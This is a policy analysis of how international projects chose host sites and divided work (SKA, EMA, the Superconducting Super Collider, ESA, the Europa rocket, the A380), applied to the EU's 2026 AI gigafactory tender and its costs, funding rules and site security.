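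An expert committee compared the bids to host the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) telescope on 17 factors. Moran, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2012), in *Report and Recommendation of the SKA Site Advisory Committee (SSAC)*, preferred southern Africa but thought either site could host the telescope. Southern Africa scored 10.40 and Australia and New Zealand 9.60, where 10 points each would have meant no significant difference. Southern Africa did better on five of the seven scientific and technical factors and on all four cost factors. The telescope would draw about 110 megawatts continuously, and southern Africa had an existing grid and cheaper power. Australia and New Zealand did better on the remaining six factors, which covered matters such as law, customs and security.

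The weights for those scores were fixed before the committee began. Science and technology counted for 75 per cent and the other scored factors for 25. The committee's chair later told the project's board that the bids would have tied if the weights had been 66 and 34. Fixing the weights in advance made it harder for either bidder to change them in its own favour, but Australia and New Zealand still disputed the findings.

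The committee had treated the SKA as a single instrument and had not considered dividing it. The board feared that the losing country would leave, taking its money and its own telescope project with it. Both countries had started large telescope projects at the proposed sites, partly as insurance against losing, and had together invested an estimated total of more than €300 million. These commitments became an argument for using both sites. National AI computing centres could have the same effect if members start them before agreeing on a joint site.

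A working group had six weeks to study splitting the telescope between two sites. It found that the full telescope could do its science from two sites, but with no scientific, technical or operational advantage over one. Two sites would also cost more to build and run and would add risk. In the first phase, though, a split would let the project use South Africa's and Australia's own telescopes. In May 2012, about three months after the experts recommended southern Africa, the members gave it most of the dishes and gave Australia the low-frequency antennas and some dishes. South Africa's science minister called the decision "unexpected", since the search had been for a single site, but accepted the compromise (Pandor, in *Square Kilometre Array site decision*).

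Nobody had a detailed figure for the extra cost of a second site when the members voted. Planners had estimated in 2009 that a second set of infrastructure would cost about €200 million, and in 2012 the chair of the board assumed an increase of about 10 per cent. The members later capped the cost of the first phase at €650 million. The 2009 estimate, though early and rough, was almost a third of that cap.

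By 2015 the project had reduced the number of new African dishes from 190 to 133, halved the number of Australian antenna stations and postponed the 60 extra dishes planned for Australia. After another cost increase of about €150 million, it cut the African dishes to 130 in 2017, as Physics World's *Cutbacks hit radio telescope project* reported. The split was only part of the reason, because estimates had risen across the whole project, but paying for two sets of roads, cables and power supplies from a fixed budget left less money for antennas.

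The split did little direct harm to the science because the members divided the telescope by function. Low-frequency antennas and dishes do different jobs, and the working group warned that performance would suffer only if a single instrument was split between the sites. Training an AI model at one site and running the finished model at others would follow the same principle, but splitting the training cluster between two sites might not. Governing two sites was slow, however. The agreements with the two hosts took ten years, and during that time each host tried to run its part as independently as it could.

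### The European Medicines Agency: drawing lots

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the whole EU, is a regulator rather than a research facility, but the contest over its seat was of the same kind. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the agency had to leave London, and the other 27 governments had to choose a new host. AFP's *Amsterdam wins battle to host EU medicines agency after Brexit* (2017) reports that the Commission assessed the bids on matters such as transport, schools and jobs for spouses. One diplomat told AFP that his country had studied game theory to prepare for the vote.

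EU governments voted in three rounds on 20 November 2017 to choose a new site for the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In the second round, Milan received 12 votes, Amsterdam 9 and Copenhagen 5, according to Nordic Life Science's *Amsterdam selected as new location for EMA*. Most of Copenhagen's votes then went to Amsterdam, and the last round ended 13 to 13. The Estonian minister chairing the meeting drew lots, as the rules required, and Amsterdam won. An Italian minister compared the result to "losing a final on penalties" (Baczynska, *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky-dip thriller*). Italy and Milan later challenged the decision in the EU's Court of Justice and lost.

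A lottery can give North and South the same expected payoff as the side payment without money changing hands. If a coin toss decides who hosts, each has an even chance of 6 or 4 and so expects 5. Both must agree to the draw beforehand, because the loser would rather reopen the question afterwards. In EMA's case, continuing to argue was also an unusually bad alternative, because it risked leaving the agency with no seat in the Union. EMA said on the day of the vote that it had to be working in its new city by 30 March 2019, just over 16 months later.

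Choosing the site therefore took almost no time, but the move was expensive and disruptive. EMA was tied to a London lease until 2039, with about £500 million in rent outstanding. RAPS (2019), an outlet for regulatory professionals, reported that in June 2019, 464 of the agency's 776 staff had moved to the Netherlands and 312 were working remotely, mostly from London. The agency expected to lose between 20 and 25 per cent of its staff. By then 125 had left, according to Agence Europe's *European Medicines Agency is having difficulty continuing its activities*.

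EMA had sorted its work into three priority levels so that it could drop the least urgent first. Its *European Medicines Agency Brexit preparedness business continuity plan* provided for cuts if the agency lost more staff than it could replace. EMA stopped most work on guidelines, most meetings of its expert working parties, much of its international work and the routine publication of clinical trial data. Pink Sheet's *Brexit Bites EMA* singled out the halt to publishing trial data, a project the agency had favoured. In November 2019, when its permanent building was ready, EMA was still concentrating on core tasks and planning to restart the rest with fewer people (Wathion (2019), in *From relocation towards a business recovery pathway*).

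Leaving London caused these losses, and a move to Milan would have caused some too, but the choice of city still mattered. Zee Business' *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky dip thriller* reports that EMA had warned that many staff might quit if governments picked a less attractive city. EMA had also said that losing more staff than expected could stop its operations. The lottery was tolerable because the voting had already reduced the field to two cities. A draw among all the bidders could have picked a city that few of the agency's specialists would move to. A body that tests AI models would face the same danger, since its value also lies largely in staff who can resign.

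### The Superconducting Super Collider: a winner and then nothing

The United States ran the cleanest of these contests, for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for a ring-shaped tunnel 87 kilometres long. The federal Department of Energy invited bids in 1987, and about 25 states responded. A committee of the national academies of science and engineering shortlisted the best-qualified sites, and in November 1988 the department chose one near Waxahachie, Texas. Texas pledged about $1 billion. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the builders had spent some $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

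One explanation for the collider's loss of support in Congress is the site contest. While the site was undecided, members from 25 states had a reason to vote for the collider because their state might get it. Afterwards, most of them were being asked to fund construction in Texas. This follows the logic of local benefits and shared costs, except that only one district received a local project. The space station offers some support for this explanation. It had contractors in many states, as well as foreign partners, and it survived in the House of Representatives by one vote in June 1993, the day before the House voted heavily against the collider.

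The timing fits less well. If the losing states had simply lost interest, support should have collapsed soon after November 1988. But in 1991 the House voted 251 to 165 against ending the project, and a majority there did not turn against it until June 1992. The Senate supported the collider until almost the end, voting 57 to 42 for it in September 1993, although nearly every senator represented a state without the site.

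The estimated price rose from about $4.4 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991 and more than $10 billion by 1993. It rose partly because later figures included more inflation and partly because designers had to enlarge and rework the magnets. The large foreign contributions that the government had promised Congress never arrived. By 1993 the Cold War had ended, and the new Congress was looking for ways to cut the deficit.

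Cost growth and missing foreign money therefore explain the cancellation better than resentment over the site. The contest probably still made the collider easier to cancel, because few members of Congress from outside Texas had a local reason to defend it once costs rose. The location may also have added to the cost. Illinois had offered a site at Fermilab, where an existing accelerator could have fed the new one, while Texas had to build everything from scratch. CERN, by contrast, reused the tunnel of an earlier machine for its Large Hadron Collider. Schopper (2015), who led CERN when it won approval for the earlier machine, suggests in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* that without that tunnel the new collider's chances of approval could have been marginal.

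### Which endings kept a single good site

The side payment, the long wait and the lottery each produced a single workable site. The American contest did too, but the site did not last. Only the SKA's members gave up on a single site, which they could do because their telescope had separable parts. Five well-known cases cannot show how often each way of settling a contest works, and contests that collapsed before anyone drew up a shortlist would leave less of a record.

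In all five cases, experts or officials assessed the candidate sites before the final choice. This made the political decision less risky because all the finalists were at least workable. The safeguard was weaker at JET, where members changed the criteria during their dispute and ended up with two finalists that had scored poorly on handling radioactive material. A federation choosing an AI site could first set minimum standards for power, security and staffing, then bargain only over the sites that meet them.

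Of the ways these site disputes ended, waiting would work worst for AI. JET's design was still worth building after two years of argument, but at the recent pace of growth, a planned AI site would fall far behind the largest ones in that time. A lottery among qualified sites takes a day, but it gives the losers no stake in the project to defend when costs rise. Compensation takes longer to negotiate, though Europe and Japan showed that members can agree on it before they name the host. It also gives the losers contracts and posts that depend on the project going ahead. The states that lost to Texas had no similar guarantee.

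## Where public AI computing is being built

The EU is running a site contest for AI gigafactories, like those for ITER and JET but with up to seven winners. It grew out of a programme of AI factories, which are public supercomputers equipped for AI, with staff who help small firms use them. EuroHPC is setting up 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has about the computing capacity of 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

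In 2025 the Commission announced three to five larger facilities, called AI gigafactories. It received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 member states. When EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026, it offered to support up to seven gigafactories and expected them to be spread across at least seven member states. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* links the increase to the strong interest in 2025. But an expression of interest costs very little to submit, so the 76 replies don't show how many of the groups that wanted a site would pay for one.

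EuroHPC's main reason for the programme is sovereignty. It wants European researchers, companies and public bodies to be able to train and run large models on machines that no foreign government can cut off or search. The EU relies on other countries for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. EuroHPC also aims for geographical spread, so it encourages cross-border bids, which could serve more national and regional groups of researchers and small firms, and so contribute to a "more balanced and integrated pan-European AI landscape".

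Electricity, resilience and political support are better reasons for having seven sites than sovereignty or access. Sovereignty does not require seven, since a single site in the EU would also be under European law. Access does not obviously require them either, because users throughout Europe can already apply for time on EuroHPC's supercomputers, wherever the machines are.

### What the tender offers

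EuroHPC divided the tender into two lots, for medium and large gigafactories, and each site is to grow in two phases.

| | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum capacity in phase 1 (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity in phase 2 (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
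| Further EU money per project in phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The winning consortium raises the money to build a gigafactory and pays for the building, electricity and staff. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The EU and the participating governments do not pay for construction, but they promise to buy computing time for five years, starting when the site is running and has passed a technical audit. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more governments must at least match them.

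The 17 per cent cap makes the largest sums in the table hard to reach. A large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone to receive the full €1 billion from the EU over both phases. If it spent €4 billion, it could receive at most €680 million.

Most of the public money is also uncertain. The planned total is €10 billion, half from the EU and half from national governments, which the Commission hopes will attract another €20 billion from private investors. Only the first phase is firmly committed, with €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from governments. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which all 27 member states must approve. Seven host countries would give the gigafactories more defenders in the budget talks than the Superconducting Super Collider had in Congress, but as many as 20 governments could have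 no site to defend.

### What the chip counts mean

The tender sets minimums of 25,000, 40,000, 75,000 and 100,000 for different lots and phases. Reports describe these figures as numbers of chips, but they measure computing capacity. EuroHPC calculates this by multiplying the number of chips by a performance score on which the H100, a chip from 2022, counts as 1. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system scores 7.26 per chip, so about 13,800 of those chips would satisfy the 100,000 minimum. Agence Europe reports that a medium site must start with 25,000 high-performance processors, but the actual number could be as low as 3,400.

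EuroHPC defines a gigafactory as having at least three to four times the capacity of the best AI factory. In phase 1, however, a medium site needs only about the capacity of JUPITER, an existing European supercomputer, and a large site needs about 1.7 times as much, so no site has to meet the definition. Seven sites with the minimum required capacity would together have 220,000 H100 equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2. If the next EU budget provides no funding, the programme could therefore end with seven sites that are each not much bigger than JUPITER.

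Consortia may build more at their own expense, and the scoring gives them some incentive to do so. A large bid gains 5 points out of 100 in the final ranking if it offers 200,000 H100 equivalents in phase 2 instead of 100,000. Offering more than 200,000 earns no further points, and the ceiling on EU funding stays the same either way.

### How national money spreads the sites

EuroHPC JU's sites are spread across countries mainly because it cannot award a contract unless the host government has firmly committed its share of the funding for the first phase. There is no quota of sites per country. A government may limit its commitment to the highest-ranked bid on its territory, in which case the country's other bids drop out. If the three best bids for large sites all came from one country that would fund only one, the other two places would go to weaker bids from other countries.

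By the time the tender opened, 18 governments had signed the joint procurement agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Nine had not, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria. Haeck (2026) reported in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain were backing the largest sites, so five governments were competing for three places. Portugal's candidate is Sines, a port with undersea cables and a good power supply. The government is offering up to €200 million for computing time there, the amount a large site needs in phase 1, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

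A government whose country wins no site keeps its money. EuroHPC JU said in answers published before the tender that such a government may buy computing time at another country's gigafactory but does not have to. The tender also offers losing countries nothing like the contracts and posts that Japan received for giving up its bid to host ITER. These terms keep the contest simple, but they make most of the national money available only to projects built in the country that provides it.

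The rules also favour bids with sites in different countries. If a bid has several sites in one country, the EU buys computing time only from the largest. If the sites are in different countries, the EU can buy from one in each, in proportion to their chips, as long as one site in the project reaches full size and the smaller ones do something useful for it, such as providing backup. The main site of a large gigafactory also needs only 75,000 H100 equivalents if other sites bring the total to 100,000. The project would then qualify for twice as much EU money as a medium one without having a bigger main site.

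Nokia and four other companies plan to bid for an AI gigafactory spread across four countries, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). The sites would be in Oulu, Finland; Iru, Estonia; Valmiera, Latvia; and a Swedish location that the partners have yet to choose. The partners intend to run them as a single gigafactory, with Nokia supplying the network between them.

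The scoring does little to favour cross-border bids. EuroHPC can give them extra credit under a criterion worth at most 4 of the 100 points in the final ranking, and every bid needs at least 2.5 of those 4 points to stay in the contest. The funding rules are a much stronger incentive to bid across borders.

EuroHPC published the scoring weights for all its selection criteria before any bids arrived, so governments cannot easily change the criteria midway as they did at JET. It also said that member states would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids. Governments still have some influence, however, because the Governing Board makes the final choice and participating states hold half its votes.

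### Who will use the machines

The public buyers will get a share of each site's computing time for five years, but EuroHPC has not fixed the percentage, which depends on the price each consortium offers. The cap implies a rough upper limit. If governments only match the EU, public purchases come to at most 34 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. An operator that wants to recover its costs in five years must also earn enough to pay for the building, electricity and staff, so the public share of the time will be below 34 per cent if public and private customers pay the same price. A discount for the public buyers would raise their share.

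In the first contracts, half of the public computing time at medium sites and 40 per cent at large ones goes to ready-made AI services, such as access to finished models, which suit public offices and small firms. The rest goes to platforms on which developers can build and train their own models. A public laboratory that needed most of a site for one big training run would have to schedule it around commercial customers. EuroHPC JU asks operators to provide a single large block of time for such runs, but only "on a best-efforts basis".

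The EU's AI gigafactory tender allows very large cloud companies (hyperscalers) to act as anchor customers, whose long contracts for large amounts of capacity make a site easier to finance. These may include American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They can run their part of the capacity themselves, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions. Operators must have a plan for winning more European customers over time. Open Future, a European think tank, points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the companies with enough demand to make the sites financially viable are likely to include those whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. It also questions whether Europe's AI companies and researchers will need machines of this type and size.

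Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that there is demand for AI computing but that the tender may not match it. The company is doubling the number of chips at its sold-out AI site in Munich, at a cost of nearly €250 million. But Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that its chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, has set conditions for building a gigafactory because the tender offers too little prospect of keeping one busy. Höttges is a potential bidder who would benefit from better terms, so this is partly a negotiating position. Still, it is a warning that cheap land and political will do not guarantee a data centre enough customers.

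### A slow start

The Commission had meant to open the call by the end of 2025, according to TelcoTitans' *EC's AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping*. It opened seven months late, which is how long the computing capacity of the largest single site takes to double at the pace Epoch AI has measured.

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. This doesn't necessarily show a lack of interest, because companies often file large bids in the last days before a deadline, and the original deadline was still three weeks away.

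On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to pass their budgets and commit their money. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. In the same announcement, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC also cancelled every draft and finished bid for technical reasons and told bidders to submit them again. The whole design depends on national money, which governments still had to find in the autumn after signing the procurement agreement in the summer.

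The deadline for bids to build large sites has passed. EuroHPC treats bids as confidential and will disclose nothing about the awards until it has notified the bidders, so the best guide is companies' own announcements, which describe plans rather than signed financing. In July, EuroHPC still expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the sites working within 18 months of the contracts. Bids for medium sites are now due in February, so that schedule looks optimistic for at least four of the seven sites.

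### Competition inside a country

States and regions also compete for data centres within a single country. Many American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Their incentives follow the logic of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a company will build in one of two equally suitable states, and the site would bring its host 10 in wages and construction and 6 in tax. If neither state waives the tax, each has an even chance of getting 16, so it expects 8. If only one waives it, that state gets the site and receives 10, while the other gets nothing. If both waive it, each expects 5. Each state therefore waives the tax, and both expect less than if neither had.

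The company gets its data centre in either case, so the federation as a whole gains nothing from the tax break. But a tax break can benefit the whole country if the company would otherwise have built abroad, and it can improve the choice of location if the state that offers the most is also where the site is worth the most. Competition over taxes matters less for safety than competition over permits or inspections, where a state could win a site by promising less scrutiny.

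The EU restrains this kind of bidding through its state aid rules, which limit the subsidies that governments may give to companies. The United States has no general equivalent. Governments that want to pay more than the EU's share of a gigafactory must comply with these rules. According to EuroHPC JU, consortia must also declare any land, equipment or staff that public bodies give them, which prevents a city or region from using such contributions to favour its local bidder.

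Several companies in Germany want the gigafactory award. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl. Polarise (2026), a cloud provider from Düsseldorf, announced that it would join a consortium. If the federal government funds only the best German bid, they are competing for one place. EuroHPC JU lets each country decide how much of the national share comes from regional budgets, but the national government must pay for the selected site wherever it is. Germany therefore cannot withdraw over which Land the winning site is in, and no Land can veto the result by withholding its contribution.

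### What location changes for safety

Seven gigafactories would have 28 sites to guard if each were spread across four, as the Nordic-Baltic partners plan for theirs. If each site trains its own model, a break-in exposes only that model, but if several sites hold the same weights, those weights are only as secure as the least protected site.

Even a small site is large enough to need monitoring. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk (possible large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 25,000 H100 equivalents do 10¹⁹ a second and pass the threshold in about 12 days. Every medium site could therefore train such a model in phase 1, before it grows into a real gigafactory.

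Matching the best American models would be harder. At the same efficiency, a large site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would do about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in three months, if a single customer could use the whole machine for that long. The size of future frontier models is unknown, but their developers already have far bigger sites. The EU could end up with several sites that can train a risky model but none that can train a leading one.

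Security will have little influence on which sites win. It shares one criterion with user support and general trustworthiness, and that criterion is worth only 3 of the 100 points in the final ranking. A bid needs at least 1.8 of those points to stay in the contest, so a perfect bid gains at most 1.2 points over a barely acceptable one on this criterion. A bidder loses the same amount by charging 5 per cent more than the cheapest rival. Some other criteria touch on security, including one for the supply chain, and the minimum marks should remove the worst bids. But a consortium choosing between better security and lower prices would usually gain more points by cutting prices. EuroHPC JU also does not require the sites to be able to handle classified information, so a government that fears theft by a foreign intelligence service would need to arrange further protection.

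The law is clearer about the site than about how customers use it. The companies that lead and host each project must be established in the EU, and the lead company must be under European control. Core operations and their data must stay on EU territory and under the law of a member state. A hyperscaler's own services may fall outside those conditions, so an American company could run part of a European site while remaining subject to American courts. But the duty to screen users covers every chip on the site, including those a hyperscaler rents out.

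Several authorities could ask to inspect a site. Each site's public governance body monitors the types of users and how the operator screens them, and can suggest stricter measures. National authorities supervise cybersecurity, so seven host countries would mean at least seven supervisors with different staff and practices. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a model trained anywhere in the Union, though the office is part of the Commission, which is promoting the sites. A single site would be simpler to inspect, but every other member would depend on the host to let inspectors in and to act on what they found.

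### Is dispersal or money the reason the sites are small?

The first argument for dispersing sites is that a large gigafactory, which must have 150 megawatts for computing, is easier to connect to a grid than a single one-gigawatt site. But Epoch AI's figures suggest that France or Britain could power a few gigawatt-scale sites, so the need for electricity may be a reason to build in more than one country, but not necessarily in seven.

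The power supply does not explain the low chip minimums either. The tender counts AMD's MI455X, which uses 2,500 watts, as 6.8 H100s. About 14,700 of them would meet the minimum of 100,000 H100 equivalents while using 37 megawatts, a quarter of the power that a large site must have. Cooling, networks and other equipment would use more, but a site could still hold many more chips than the minimum if the consortium could pay for them and find customers.

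A second large site would keep some public AI computing running if the first failed. Each further site adds less protection than the one before, so resilience is a weaker reason to build a seventh site than a second.

The minimum power for computing in phase 2 totals 930 megawatts across the seven sites. EuroHPC JU expects computing to take 85 to 90 per cent of a site's grid capacity, so a single site hosting the whole programme would need a connection of roughly 1,030 to 1,090 megawatts, about the size of New Carlisle, the largest data centre now operating. Because the EU is dividing the programme among seven sites, the biggest hosts get about a sixth of that each. By this measure, dispersal rather than money accounts for nearly all of the gap between one European gigafactory and the largest American site of 2026.

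Most of Europe's disadvantage comes from spending less money. The combined site would reach its full size in 2028 at the earliest and probably later, by which time the record is likely to be far higher. Europe would also have only one such site. The programme's €30 billion, spread over several years, is about 5 per cent of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are expected to invest in 2026 alone. Concentrating the money could give Europe one site of competitive size, but only for a short time.

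The comparison assumes the €30 billion would still be available if only one country could host, which is doubtful. Under present rules, a single host would have to match all €5 billion of the EU's money itself unless other governments volunteered to help. Those governments have promised money for machines on their own territory. Private investors might also hesitate, because one giant site would need as many customers as seven smaller ones.

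A compromise would be to build two or three sites and let governments without one pay cash for guaranteed computing time. Three sites would average 310 megawatts each for computing, twice the minimum for a large gigafactory, and would still provide backup. The tender already allows governments to buy time abroad, but they would need to commit to doing so before they know who will host. Europe and Japan agreed on the loser's compensation for ITER before they knew which of them would host it. EuroHPC also asked governments to commit before the contest, but only to sites in their own countries.

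## How dividing the work between members affects cost and safety

A member that loses the bid to host a joint project can still win contracts, as Japan did at ITER. Joint projects divide work in two main ways. Under geographic return, the centre uses a common budget to give each member's firms contracts in proportion to what that member pays in. With in-kind contributions, a member covers part of its share by supplying finished parts or services from its own firms at home.

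Whether the centre buys a part or a member contributes it affects quality, because this determines who holds the contract. A centre that buys a part can refuse to pay for bad work. If a member contributes the part, the supplier answers to that member's government and the centre has less power to insist on changes. ITER, the international fusion project, relies heavily on parts contributed by members, and some of them turned out to be misaligned.

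### How geographic return works

The European Space Agency, or ESA, tracks geographic return with a return coefficient:

Return coefficient = member's share of the value of all contracts / member's share of all contributions

A coefficient of 1 means a member's firms received exactly their share. Suppose three members pay €100 million into a programme, and the agency spends €80 million of it on contracts.

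| Member | Contribution (€ million) | Contracts (€ million) | Share of contracts | Return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 44 | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 30% | 1.00 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 15% | 0.75 |

Moving €4 million of work from A's firms to C's would bring all three coefficients to 1. But ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest. Suppose €8 million of C's new total of €16 million paid for routine building work that counted at half its value. C would then have €12 million of a weighted total of €76 million, and its coefficient would be 0.79. C therefore has a claim to some of the technically demanding work, where a weak supplier can do the most harm.

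ESA calculates the coefficient both overall and for each programme, and a member's surplus in one programme cannot offset a shortfall in another. It also audits firms' nationality by checking where they have their registered office, make decisions and do research, and where the work will take place. Companies that want a contract must therefore choose their partners partly by country.

The rule gives governments a reason to keep paying. *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994) reports that returns were very uneven in the 1960s at ESRO, ESA's predecessor for research satellites. France had a return coefficient of about 2, Italy about 0.75, and Spain and Denmark between 0.3 and 0.4. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites that had gone far over budget and gave its industry very little work.

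Keeping members in makes the programme less efficient. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* notes that geo-return can add complexity, raise costs and strain timetables. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called the policy a major obstacle to Europe's ability to keep up in the launch market. According to European Spaceflight, ESA achieves coefficients of 0.9 to 0.95 for all members over five years. These figures must be minimums, because the members' coefficients always average 1 when weighted by their contributions.

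ESA has proposed a different approach, called "fair contribution", for a programme to develop new European launch services. Companies would choose their partners freely, and governments would then adjust their payments to match the contracts their firms had won. In the example, A would pay €55 million and C €15 million, and no work would move. The approach depends on A agreeing to pay more. If A refuses and C still cuts its payment, the programme loses €5 million.

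### The square-root rule

A rule of thumb associated with the British defence economist Keith Hartley estimates the cost of dividing the work. If one country could develop something for C, n partners will together pay C × √n, or C/√n each. A project that would cost one country €10 billion would therefore cost four partners €20 billion, or €5 billion each.

Each partner still pays half of what it would have paid alone, which explains why governments join such projects despite the waste. But if one of the four did all the work and the others sent money, the total would stay at €10 billion and each would pay €2.5 billion, half of what each pays when they divide the work. Each additional partner also reduces the others' costs by less. Going from four partners to nine lowers each one's cost from €5 billion to €3.3 billion, while the total rises to €30 billion.

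The evidence for the square-root rule is thin. Hartley, in *The Economics of Smart Defense*, blames the inefficiency of joint defence projects on work-sharing and on duplicate organisations for buying equipment and managing industry. That supports the idea that partners raise costs, but not the square-root relationship. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested whether European defence and aerospace projects became less efficient as the number of countries grew. They found no evidence that more partners lengthened development. A regression on a small sample and a comparison of Airbus with Boeing gave similar results, but Hartley and Braddon warn that poor data made the question hard to test.

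This finding does not refute the rule, because a project can stay on schedule by spending more. Still, it would be surprising if four partners doubled the cost of a project without slowing it down. The deeper problem is that the single-country cost is always an estimate, because nobody develops the same aircraft both alone and with partners. Governments also tend to share their largest and most difficult projects, which might have run over budget anyway.

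The square-root rule also gives the same answer however the partners organise themselves. If four firms must each settle technical details directly with all the others, six pairs have to agree. If one firm leads and the other three deal only with it, three pairs do. With seven firms, the numbers are 21 and six.

The rule is more relevant to a joint laboratory, where members would divide the research and engineering, than to the EU's gigafactories. For the gigafactories, with seven hosts and €30 billion, it would imply that one country could get the same result for about €11 billion. The rule is far too pessimistic here because it covers development, while a large part of a computing site's budget goes on chips, which cost the same whether one government or seven order them.

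### Europa: a rocket without an integrator

Dividing the work can also produce a faulty product. The danger is greatest at the interfaces, where one team's work has to fit another's. A divided project needs an integrator, a firm or agency responsible for making all the parts work together, but the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) did not have one.

ELDO divided the work on its rocket, Europa, by country. Britain built the first stage from a cancelled missile, France built the second, Germany built the third, and Italy supplied the test satellite. Time magazine put Britain's share of the cost at 38.79 per cent, France's at 23.93 and Germany's at 22.01. Each government placed the contracts for its own part, so in effect the members contributed in kind. ELDO could do little more than check the cost estimates.

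Krige and Russo give two reasons for this arrangement. The British stage was almost ready to fly while Germany was starting nearly from scratch, so handing the British contracts to a new organisation made little sense. Rockets also had military uses, and each government wanted to decide how much of its know-how its partners would get. Governments that build AI together would have the same motive for keeping their contracts at home.

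The first Europa II lifted off from French Guiana on 5 November 1971. It flew normally for 130 seconds. Then several things went wrong at once, including a guidance computer failure, and the rocket broke up 20 seconds later. General Robert Aubinière, who ran the French space agency and was about to take over ELDO, led the inquiry.

The inquiry's report was damning, according to Krige and Russo's *A History of the European Space Agency* (2000). ELDO had no central team with technical authority over the whole rocket. Most of its contracts were deficient, for example with incomplete specifications, and some of the most basic technical documents did not exist. In the third stage, the wiring between a section built by the company MBB and one built by ERNO followed "none of the elementary rules" for separating signals from power supplies, or for screening and earthing. Nobody took responsibility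 for this wiring, not even the firm in charge of the stage. The inquiry thought that such simple faults had probably stopped the computer. The computer was a prototype from a fighter aircraft programme, which had since replaced it.

There was a similar gap between countries. Badenoch writes in *Europe goes up with a bang* that the British company Marconi supplied guidance and control units without explaining them, and the German team that installed them did not know how they worked.

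However, MBB and ERNO were both German. The clearest wiring fault lay inside one country's stage, so national borders do not fully explain it. The more general cause was that nobody had both the authority to inspect the connection and responsibility for it. Dividing the work by country made this more likely, because governments had deliberately kept ELDO weak.

Europa had other problems too. In November 1968 its third stage stopped five seconds after ignition, apparently because of a helium leak and strong vibrations, which could happen in any rocket. ELDO's budget grew to almost four times the original estimate, and Britain lost interest in paying for launchers. The inquiry believed that Europa II could still achieve a normal success rate if ELDO got more money and real authority over contractors. Instead, the governments stopped the programme in April 1973, when the next rocket was on its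 way to the launch site and Europa had not yet put a satellite into orbit.

ESRO's members also quarrelled over contracts, but they paid into a central fund, and ESRO's own managers placed the contracts. On 5 December 1968, six days after the third-stage failure, ESRO launched its third satellite in little more than six months. ESRO had an easier task, since American rockets carried its satellites and a small satellite is easier to build than a three-stage launcher. The comparison still suggests that geographic return is less harmful than in-kind contributions, as long as the central organisation controls the contracts.

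### The A380: two versions of the same software

Airbus was a single company when it built the A380, a very large passenger aircraft, but it had not fully merged its national parts. France built the nose sections, Germany the fuselages, Britain the wings and Spain the tails, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006). Each aircraft also travelled between the two main partners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall*. Fuselage sections went from Hamburg to Toulouse for assembly, then the assembled aircraft flew to Hamburg for its paint and cabin and back to Toulouse for delivery.

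Noël Forgeard, then the chief executive, had tried and failed to move engineers in all four countries to a single design system. The German and Spanish offices used version 4 of the design software Catia, while the French and British offices used version 5. Shelley explains in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* that engineers in Hamburg could not add their wiring changes to the shared three-dimensional model in France. The wiring did not fit when it reached the assembly line in Toulouse.

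The Airbus A380 fell two years behind schedule. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* puts the cost to Airbus's parent company at about €5 billion in lost profits. It also reports that Christian Streiff, who briefly ran Airbus in 2006, blamed part of the trouble on the company's incomplete integration.

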